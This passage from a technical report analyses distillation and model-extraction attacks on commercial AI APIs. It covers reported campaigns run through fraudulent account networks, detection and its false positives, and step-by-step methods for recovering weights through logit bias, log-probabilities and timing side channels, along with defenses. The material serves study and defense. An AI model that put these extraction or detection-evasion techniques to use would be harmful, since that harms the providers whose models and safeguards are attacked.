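An account can therefore make at most $b + rT$ requests in any period of $T$ seconds. The bucket size $b$ limits short bursts, and the refill rate $r$ limits the long-run average. With $b = 60$ and $r = 1$, a customer who has been idle can send 60 requests at once and then one per second, or at most 86,460 in a day. A provider may run a second bucket that limits the amount of text, because summarizing a book takes far more computation than answering a one-line question.

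This limit works well against a single account. A faulty program cannot crowd out other customers, and someone with one stolen key can run up only a limited bill. But a person with $N$ accounts can make up to $N(b + rT)$ requests.

A limit of 100 requests a day per account would hurt honest customers, since a coding agent, which calls a model repeatedly while it writes software, can use that many in an afternoon. Someone with 24,000 accounts could still make 2.4 million requests a day, and 16 million in less than a week. The number of accounts and the 16 million requests come from a real case.

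### The campaigns that providers reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Lawfare, Google described a much smaller case the same month, with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

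The February campaigns targeted Claude's distinctive skills, mainly coding, software tool use and multi-step work. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which produces a training signal for another model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

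By September, Anthropic had attributed about 190 million exchanges to five companies, nearly twelve times the February total. Alibaba accounted for over 151 million between May and July, Moonshot for over 23 million in the same months, DeepSeek for over 12.1 million in 14 days of July, Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) for over 3.4 million in 17 days, and Xiaomi for over 400,000 in 20 days. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the periods differ. But Alibaba's exchanges alone averaged more than 1.6 million a day for three months, so Anthropic's defenses were not stopping the collection quickly.

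OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. One method was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and ask a model there to write it out. The activity began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fit the extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI had fully disrupted by 28 July.

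The table divides the reported requests by the reported accounts.

| Campaign | Period | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek together (Anthropic, February) | Not given | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba at its peak (Anthropic, September) | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to about 860 a day |
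| Xiaomi (Anthropic, September) | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests (Anthropic, September) | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |
| Extraction requests (OpenAI) | 2 days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | At most about 2 a day |

Only Alibaba's accounts sent enough requests for a strict daily limit to affect them, and many software companies send that much traffic from a single account. A limit low enough to catch two requests a day would be unusable. The averages hide differences between accounts. In the February case, Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each. OpenAI's figure counts only requests that fit the pattern, so the same users may have sent many others.

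### The price of an account

Limits per account still have a use, because they force an attacker to obtain more accounts. If a campaign needs $Q$ answers, each account yields $L$ answers before the provider bans it, and a new account costs $c$ dollars to set up, then the accounts cost

$$\frac{cQ}{L}$$

in total. For the February campaigns, $Q$ is 16 million and $L$ is about 670. If a fake account cost $10 (an invented figure), the whole set would cost about $240,000, or 1.5 cents per exchange. For comparison, DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at $5.6 million. At $100 per account the bill would be $2.4 million, which a company might notice. If OpenAI's attackers used each account for only four requests, even $10 accounts would cost $2.50 per request. Raising $c$ therefore hurts most when an attacker spreads requests thinly, which is where rate limits do least.

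Customer verification raises $c$. A provider can ask for a working phone number, check a company's registration, or require an identity document and a live photograph. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. By September it could also require proof of identity from existing customers who seemed to be reselling Claude or connecting from a country it does not serve, and it banned those who failed the check.

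A thief with a stolen key bypasses verification because the key's owner has already completed it. Criminals can also use other people's identities to pass. The group that wanted the unreleased Claude model also sent victims to a fake verification page, which forwarded their details to a real service. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the group took over the verified session.

Stricter checks also turn away some honest customers or make them wait. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and making AI products easy to access. A provider that asked for a passport before the first request would probably lose students and small firms to competitors that did not.

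### Resellers and proxy networks

Few distillers need to create the accounts themselves. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so intermediaries known as *transfer stations* sell access there. A transfer station's software forwards each customer's request through one of thousands of accounts and returns the answer. When the provider bans an account, the software switches to another.

Anthropic found one such network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts running at once. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so a single account might send a student's homework question and then part of a distillation campaign. One network can also serve several AI companies. Some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

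On 8 September, NSA, CISA and the FBI described other routes in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They list the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms that host the models, and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface. Aggregators automatically obscure information about their users, so the provider may see only the aggregator. The agencies also report that companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used software that automatically switched traffic to another route when one failed.

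Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek gathered training data without having to write their own prompts, by sending Claude requests from people who thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model. The companies showed these people Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. DeepSeek selected users of certain coding programs, which it recognized by text in their requests. Some of the forwarded material was sensitive, including working passwords for a Russian government database.

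Forwarding real users' requests undermines one way of detecting distillation. A company that writes its own prompts tends to repeat a structure, but users' questions vary as much as any other traffic. The provider has to find another sign, such as the account, the network or a fixed instruction that the forwarding company adds.

A distiller can also avoid the provider's API. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors, who had collected them through other companies' applications and routing services. Account checks cannot prevent such sales, because a paying user has already received the text. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company to collect conversations with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

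Customers of these services also take a risk. One group advertised cheap Claude access but served a different model, and it used its software to steal customers' real Anthropic credentials, which it sold to other resellers. Someone else could then use the stolen accounts for a distillation campaign.

### Detection across accounts

Researchers looked for signs of extraction in customers' queries before language models became commercially important. In 2019, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues proposed PRADA, a detector for image classifiers and similar models. It measures how far each new query lies from the customer's nearest earlier query. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time often made new images by slightly altering old ones, which produced a different distribution. PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that the distances no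 longer fit the curve. In the paper's tests, it caught every earlier extraction attack with no false alarms.

But PRADA examines one customer at a time, and its test needs enough queries to show a distribution. Four requests from each of 4,000 accounts would give it almost no data on any one account. Providers now look for links between accounts instead.

Suppose accounts A and B pay with the same card, and accounts B and C send the same unusual prompt within seconds of each other all day. A detection program can link any two accounts that share something unusual, then group all accounts connected by these links into a cluster. A and C share nothing directly, but both belong to the cluster because they are linked to B. The provider can then measure the cluster's total traffic or apply a single rate limit to the whole cluster.

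In the February case, DeepSeek's accounts were linked by identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek spread its requests across the accounts to get more answers and avoid detection. Coordinating accounts this way also makes them easier to recognize as a network.

Prompts are harder to judge. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all exercising the same narrow skill. Alibaba made detection easier by adding a fixed instruction to each request in its attempt to extract Claude's reasoning. Another company tried more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different extraction technique, and used the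 successful ones in a larger campaign. A provider that notices such trials could act before the larger campaign starts.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price. An ordinary business usually starts with a few tests and expands later, while an operator who expects a ban has reason to use an account heavily from the first day. A patient operator could evade these checks by raising usage slowly across more accounts, but this would cost more.

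A provider that finds a network of accounts may prefer not to ban them one by one. Anthropic, for example, first tries to link the activity to an organization so that it can act against everything the organization uses. The results are mixed. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Sharing information between providers could make such moves harder. If one company finds a proxy's network addresses or a repeated prompt and shares them, others can search their own logs for the same signs. The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare their data because each may see only a small part of a campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to cooperate, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. OpenAI gave its July findings to the Frontier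 Model Forum, an industry body, and to government channels.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that distillation is ultimately a technical question. Semafor reports that the company uses both machine learning and human reviewers against it. Software can search millions of accounts, but a person may need to decide whether a cluster of them belongs to a competitor or a university course.

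### Who gets blocked by mistake

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a false-positive rate, the share of honest accounts that its detector flags. Without that rate, readers can infer little about a detector's accuracy from the number of banned accounts.

Even a low rate can cause many mistakes, because distillers are rare. Imagine a provider with 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of these will flag 21,600. If it also flags 1% of the honest accounts, it adds 99,760 innocent customers, and only about 18% of its alarms are correct. To get above 95%, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 10,000. (The 24,000 is Anthropic's figure, and the other numbers are invented.)

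Requiring several signals at once greatly reduces false positives if the signals are independent. If two signals each flag 1% of honest accounts by chance, only 0.01% would trigger both. But the same habits often produce several signals. A university group may pay for all its accounts with one card, use one network and send thousands of copies of a test prompt the night before a deadline. A company that moves an established product to a new provider may use its full allowance on the first day. Both would look suspicious by most of the criteria above.

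Security researchers are also hard to distinguish from attackers, because prompt matching can identify a technique but not the motive. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, an independent group tested the replay of encrypted reasoning on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. OpenAI dates its first suspicious activity to the first week of that month, so some of that activity could in principle have been the researchers' own. OpenAI has confirmed the weaknesses the researchers reported.

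The harm from a mistake also varies. A person whose request fails can try again, but a business that loses its account may be unable to offer its own product until someone answers its appeal. If providers exchange lists of suspicious customers, one wrong entry could put a firm under suspicion at several companies. Sharing prompts and network addresses for others to investigate is safer than sharing conclusions about customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, but a customer suspected by mistake might never learn why the answers got worse.

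The government's response could affect people who are never banned. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, accepts that the threat is serious but warns that a badly calibrated policy could inadvertently harm the wider AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* also aims to raise awareness without discouraging authorized distillation. Such statements are of little use to a small research group that has just lost access and needs a reason for the ban and someone to appeal to.

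### How strong the attributions are

The strength of the evidence for the accusations varies by claim. There is good evidence that large fraudulent networks exist, since Anthropic and OpenAI run separate services that such networks used, and both have published detailed counts. Outside researchers have confirmed that one of the extraction methods worked. It is harder to show who directed the accounts.

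Anthropic says it identified the three developers in February with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity fit its product plans. This evidence is specific and would be persuasive if outsiders could inspect it, but Anthropic has not released the underlying records. Shared proxy networks also make attribution harder, because linking an account to a network does not establish which customer sent a particular request.

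OpenAI has made a narrower claim with less support. It attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the operators were one actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution in OpenAI's post. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded.

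Moonshot denied in July making its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The US agencies repeated the accusation in September. Four of the companies they named, including Moonshot, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that the ministry also said US companies have extensively distilled Chinese models themselves, and that some use their market power to impose unfair geographic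 restrictions on customers.

The complaint about double standards has some force. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models, and that the research institute Ai2 used both open and closed models for its Olmo series. It adds that the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. But using a model released for anyone to download is different from buying access with stolen cards. Most of the ministry's reply defends distillation as a technique, which doesn't answer the allegation of fraud.

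Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. These interests don't make the findings false, but they are a good reason for someone else to check them.

The US agencies' advisory, which looks like such a check, contains at least one serious error. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so neither model could have helped train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since they give one list for both, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period they specify.

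Their entry on Moonshot also has problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have used without a fraudulent account. The agencies also claim that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic describes no such campaign in its report of the same month. Anthropic describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable, and Zhipu gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. The agencies may have information that Anthropic left out, but until they explain the differences, the advisory adds little independent support to the companies' accusations.

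The agencies also go further than either company by calling distillation the "critical core" of these developers' work. Counts of exchanges cannot establish that, because they don't show how much of the material a developer trained on or how much its model improved. Outsiders may also be unable to confirm who controlled the accounts unless a provider lets an independent examiner see the logs. The examiner could test whether the same evidence would have implicated innocent customers, and report the error rate without publishing anyone's conversations.

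## How detailed outputs reveal a model's parameters

The campaigns in the previous section collected text, but many APIs also return numbers, such as the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. Each number gives an attacker an equation in which the model's weights are the unknowns. For a small model, a few dozen queries provide enough equations to find every weight.

### Solving for the weights of a small model

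Suppose a lender's API takes two facts about an applicant, coded as the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The model behind it is a *logistic regression*. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant $b$ (the bias) and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)}}$$

Suppose a logistic regression model has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker sends the inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and gets back 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. Applying the inverse of the logistic function, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, to these outputs gives the weighted sum of each input plus the bias, which is 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1.

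A logistic model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) ran this attack on models they had trained on public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. They calculated that the attack would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's prediction service at the time. They also trained two stand-ins for a victim's model on Amazon's commercial service and extracted them with 650 and 1,485 queries, which is still too few for a reasonable rate limit to stop.

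Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear. The attacker instead searches for weights that reproduce the model's outputs, much as in ordinary training. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknown parameters, Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to get a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

A thief may want such a copy to avoid paying for each query, or to work out which changes would get a fraudulent application past a detector. A copy can also expose training data. Tramèr and colleagues approximated a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknown weights, then used their copy to reconstruct recognizable faces of the 40 people in the original model's training set. This took about one-twentieth as many queries as reconstructing the faces through the API.

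### What rounding achieves

If the lender rounds its probabilities to one decimal, the three answers become 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The same calculation then gives weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of about 0.41. These are wrong by 10 to 20%, but they still show which fact counts for an applicant, which counts against, and roughly how much.

With more queries, the attacker can recover the lost precision. If $x_2$ stays at 0 and $x_1$ rises slowly, the output eventually changes from 0.6 to 0.7. The true probability at that point must be 0.65, which gives an exact equation again. Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on rounded outputs without this refinement. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, and one of the services they studied already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one without access to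 probabilities.

Rounding worked better for some decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. The attack on these trees uses the confidence score to identify the path an input took. Rounding gives several paths the same score, and for some trees, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to severely weaken the attack.

The lender could return only "approve" or "decline", but an attacker can still find the boundary between the two by searching for inputs where the answer flips. The labels don't reveal the overall scale of the weights and bias, since doubling them all leaves the boundary unchanged. For two-class models, this attack took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. For models with more classes, an average of 26,000 queries produced copies with over 99.9% accuracy. At Google's minimum 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries,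 those attacks would have cost about $1 and $13. Hiding a small model's scores therefore adds little to the cost of copying it, and honest customers can no longer distinguish a 51% approval from a 99% one.

### The last layer of a language model

These older methods do not scale to large language models, which have far more weights, accept only tokens as input and contain components the methods cannot handle. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) avoids most of these difficulties by attacking only the last layer.

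Before it produces logits, a language model condenses everything relevant about the text so far into a *hidden state*, a list of $d$ numbers. The last layer multiplies this list, $h$, by a matrix of weights, $W$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

The number $d$ is the model's hidden dimension, or width. It is usually a few thousand, whereas GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. A model with a vocabulary that size computes about 100,000 logits from only a few thousand numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

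A toy model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers shows how logits reveal the hidden dimension. Suppose the hidden state (1, 0) produces the logits (1, 0, 1, 2), and (0, 1) produces (0, 1, 1, −1). Then (3, 2) must produce three times the first list plus twice the second, which is (3, 2, 5, 4). Every other output is also a combination of the first two lists. Someone who sees only the logits can collect outputs until every new one is a combination of earlier ones, and then count how many were independent. That count equals the hidden dimension, which is two here.

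For a real model, the attacker sends $n$ different prompts, with $n$ larger than $d$, and puts the resulting logit vectors side by side in a matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix of the corresponding hidden states, then

$$Q = W H \quad\text{and so}\quad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le d$$

The rank is the number of independent columns. It equals $d$ unless the hidden states or the columns of $W$ lie in a space with fewer than $d$ dimensions, which is very unlikely.

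Computers store logits with limited precision, and the rounding errors make every column look slightly independent. The attacker therefore uses *singular value decomposition*, which splits a matrix into independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Patterns from the model have large singular values and those from rounding errors have tiny ones, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop between consecutive values. Carlini and colleagues tested this method on six open models. For five, their estimate was within one of the true hidden dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768, but they found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

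The same decomposition yields the weights of the last layer, though in scrambled form. It writes $Q$ as $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, and the product $U\Sigma$ equals $WG$ for some unknown $d \times d$ matrix $G$. The logits alone cannot reveal $G$, because

$$(W G)(G^{-1} h) = W h$$

A model with last layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}h$ gives exactly the same answers as the original. The ReLU network described earlier has a smaller version of this ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could narrow $G$ down to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), but the time required can grow as fast as the sixth power of $d$, and they did this only for a tiny model.

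### How log-probabilities and logit bias gave the logits away

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned complete logit vectors. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a number between −100 and 100, called a *logit bias*, to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Developers use logit bias to ban a word or make an answer follow a fixed format.

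The attacker picks the most likely token as a reference, $R$, then adds a large bias $B$ to four other tokens. All five now appear in the answer with their log-probabilities, $y$. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the normalizing term they share:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

If $B$ is 10 and the API returns −0.5 for the reference and −1.2 for token $i$, then the original logit of token $i$ was 10.7 below the reference's. The attacker repeats this with four new tokens at a time. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt and yields the complete logit vector up to one shared constant.

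Finding only the hidden dimension is much cheaper, because slightly more than $d$ tokens and slightly more than $d$ prompts are enough. With $d = 2{,}048$, that is about a million short queries. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
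| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. After they corrected for the unknown matrix $G$, the extracted weights were nearly identical to the real ones.

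Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same leak and reported it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They estimated that a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo had a hidden dimension of no more than 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true value was 4,096, a power of two, and that some faulty outputs had inflated the estimate. From that they inferred that the model had around 7 billion parameters, or more if it uses only part of its network for each token. Neither paper establishes whether the guess was correct.

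The attack recovered only the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers, because those contain nonlinear operations and the rank argument no longer applies. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, or just under 2% of the total. That is too little to run a useful copy of the model, and the researchers saw no immediate practical consequences. Their result mattered more because it showed that an outsider could extract exact weights from a commercial language model.

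Log-probabilities can also expose what a customer or provider put in the prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the probabilities of about $d$ tokens contain all the information in the final hidden state, again up to an unknown linear transformation. Its method uses this to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's outputs, which is called *inversion*.

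### Defenses and what they cost users

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. The paper discusses this and several alternatives:

| Defense | Effect on the attack | Cost to users or the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Users lose fine control over the output |
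| Offer a list of banned tokens instead | Prevents it | Users can forbid a token but not make it more or less likely |
| Forbid bias and log-probabilities in one request | Requires about 15 times as many queries | Users must choose one or the other |
| Add noise to the logits | Makes the stolen weights less accurate | Makes the probabilities less accurate |
| Limit biased queries for each prompt | Leaves too few logits to find the dimension | The provider must track queries across all accounts |
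| Put a nonlinear step in the last layer | Removes the low-rank pattern | The model becomes larger and slower |
| Add false dimensions | Makes the model look wider than it is | Slightly random outputs |

An attacker can still measure logits using logit bias alone if the API forbids combining it with log-probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the model always outputs its most likely token. The attacker looks for the smallest bias that makes another token appear instead, which equals the gap between the two logits. With binary search, each query halves the range of possible values, so about 17 queries reduce a range of 100 to less than 0.001. By testing many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

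Finlayson and colleagues also point out that once someone has collected $d$ independent outputs in full, $d$ logits from any new output determine all the rest. The initial collection is expensive, but whoever pays for it could publish the outputs for others to use. The attack's cost therefore protects a provider only if nobody has done this for its current model.

If the API adds fresh noise to every response, an attacker can send the same prompt many times and average the noise away. Carlini and colleagues therefore used noise that stayed the same whenever a prompt was repeated. They found the expected trade-off between protection and usefulness, but called the experiments preliminary. Compressing the weights of LLaMA 7B from 16 bits to 8 and then 4 did not help, since they recovered the same dimension with the same number of queries each time.

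Changing the architecture would address the cause, but the nonlinear version in the paper needs an intermediate layer wider than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final matrix alone would have more than 10 billion weights. Adding false dimensions to an existing model is much easier. In a test, the researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768.

Finlayson and colleagues doubt that providers should close the leak, because customers can use it to check what they are paying for. The set of outputs a model can produce works like a signature. If a customer's results change but the signature does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has retrained the whole model or replaced it. This is useful, especially to a customer who has tested one version and needs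 to know that it is still running. But the same measurements help a competitor, and a provider could offer this assurance more directly by announcing its updates. Restricting logit bias seems a reasonable default for a provider that wants to keep its architecture secret, as long as developers who depend on the setting have a replacement.

### What an API still reveals

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical commercial API of 2026 as much more restricted. It reports that most providers have dropped logit bias and return only the log-probability of each generated token, though individual providers may allow more or less. The paper shows that an attack called NightVision can estimate the hidden dimension even with this limited access.

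The rank argument requires the log-probabilities of the same tokens under many different prompts. Without logit bias, the attacker has to wait for a given token to appear. NightVision uses prompts that make the model's next token as unpredictable as possible, such as five random characters from different writing systems, and sets the temperature to 2 to spread the probabilities further. It sends each of 20,000 such prompts up to a million times and records every token that comes back. It then discards the prompts and tokens with the most missing entries until the remaining table is complete, and estimates its rank. The drop from real patterns to rounding errors is gradual in this table, so the estimate is less certain than before.

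Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models that they ran themselves. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, but were exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The attack typically used around 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the older attack would have needed. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, each estimate would cost $400,000. The largest setting involves 20 billion requests, roughly 130 times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months, so a provider would have a good chance of noticing.

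None of the tested models had a hidden dimension above 4,096, and even the largest sample budget was too small for Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096. Wider models need more samples. The restrictions that followed the 2024 papers therefore seem to have worked fairly well against this kind of attack, which is still possible but now costs far more and gives worse results.

### Timing

Response times reveal a model's structure in another way. They are a *side channel*, a source of information other than the output itself, like the power measurements mentioned earlier. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce its first token. In each layer it compares every token of the prompt with the others, so for long prompts this work grows with the square of the length. Ellis and colleagues model the time to the first token as

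$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\ell$ is the length of the prompt, $d$ is the hidden dimension, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the hardware and software. They estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from open models whose structure is public. An attacker who measures $T_1$ and $T_2$ for prompts of lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ can then solve for the depth:

$$L \approx \frac{T_2 - T_1}{\beta d\,(\ell_2^2 - \ell_1^2)}$$

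Anyone who knows a model's width and depth can estimate its total size. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3, each layer has about $13d^2$ weights, where $d$ is the width, or hidden dimension. The first and last layers add another $2Vd$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. With 32 layers, $d = 4{,}096$ and $V = 128{,}000$, the total is about 8 billion parameters, which is the advertised size of the smaller Llama 3 model.

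This part of the attack needs only about 10 million tokens, but it is imprecise. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by around 50% on average, even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the correct hidden dimension. A model with 8 billion parameters might appear to have 4 or 12 billion. For smaller models, the error was often above 100%. The Qwen 3.5 models did not fit the same line as the others, so an attacker would first have to guess the model's family. Ellis and colleagues did not test the method on a commercial service, where complications such as unknown chips and changing load make estimation harder.

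Timing is harder to hide than log-probabilities because every customer can measure it. Random delays slow the attack, but they average out over many requests. A provider could hold each response until the next half second, but an attacker could then lengthen a prompt until the delay jumped, just as the lender's attacker raised $x_1$ until the rounded probability changed. To hide the pattern completely, the provider would have to make every request take as long as the longest one, which few customers would accept.

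Attackers who share hardware with the model can learn more. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program on the same server recovered the size of every hidden layer in a model. The isolation that protects weights from intruders also helps against this kind of attack.

An attacker can even estimate a model's size from the text it generates. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Li that tests a model with obscure factual questions whose answers it can only have memorized. Larger models can store more facts, so the number of parameters can be estimated by comparing the model's score with those of open models of known size. Restricting numerical outputs or timing would not prevent this.

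## Copying a model by training on its outputs, and defenses that change the outputs

Restricting log-probabilities does not stop distillation, because a student can learn from the text of the answers alone.

### From prompts to a trained student

A distiller first chooses its prompts, and the think tank CNAS (2026) points out that it can target specific skills through what it asks and how often. A company that wants a better coding model would send programming tasks, preferably with tests that show whether a solution works. The distiller then collects the teacher's answers, sometimes several for each prompt, and discards refusals, duplicates and wrong results.

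The remaining prompts and answers become training data for fine-tuning. If $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of the teacher's answer, the training program adjusts the student to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p_S(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

where $p_S$ is the probability that the student gives to that token after the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. Suppose the student gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. They add 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22 to the loss, so training mostly corrects the second token, which the student found least likely. This can work with little data. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, gives the example of Stanford's Alpaca project, which fine-tuned a small open model on 52,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

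A capable distiller would probably follow distillation with *reinforcement learning* (RL). The student attempts each difficult problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the others less likely. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared distillation, RL, and distillation followed by RL on three sets of math problems. RL alone beat distillation alone for almost every model they tried. Distillation followed by RL beat both, though they had the resources to test it only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

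They explain this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that the student solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

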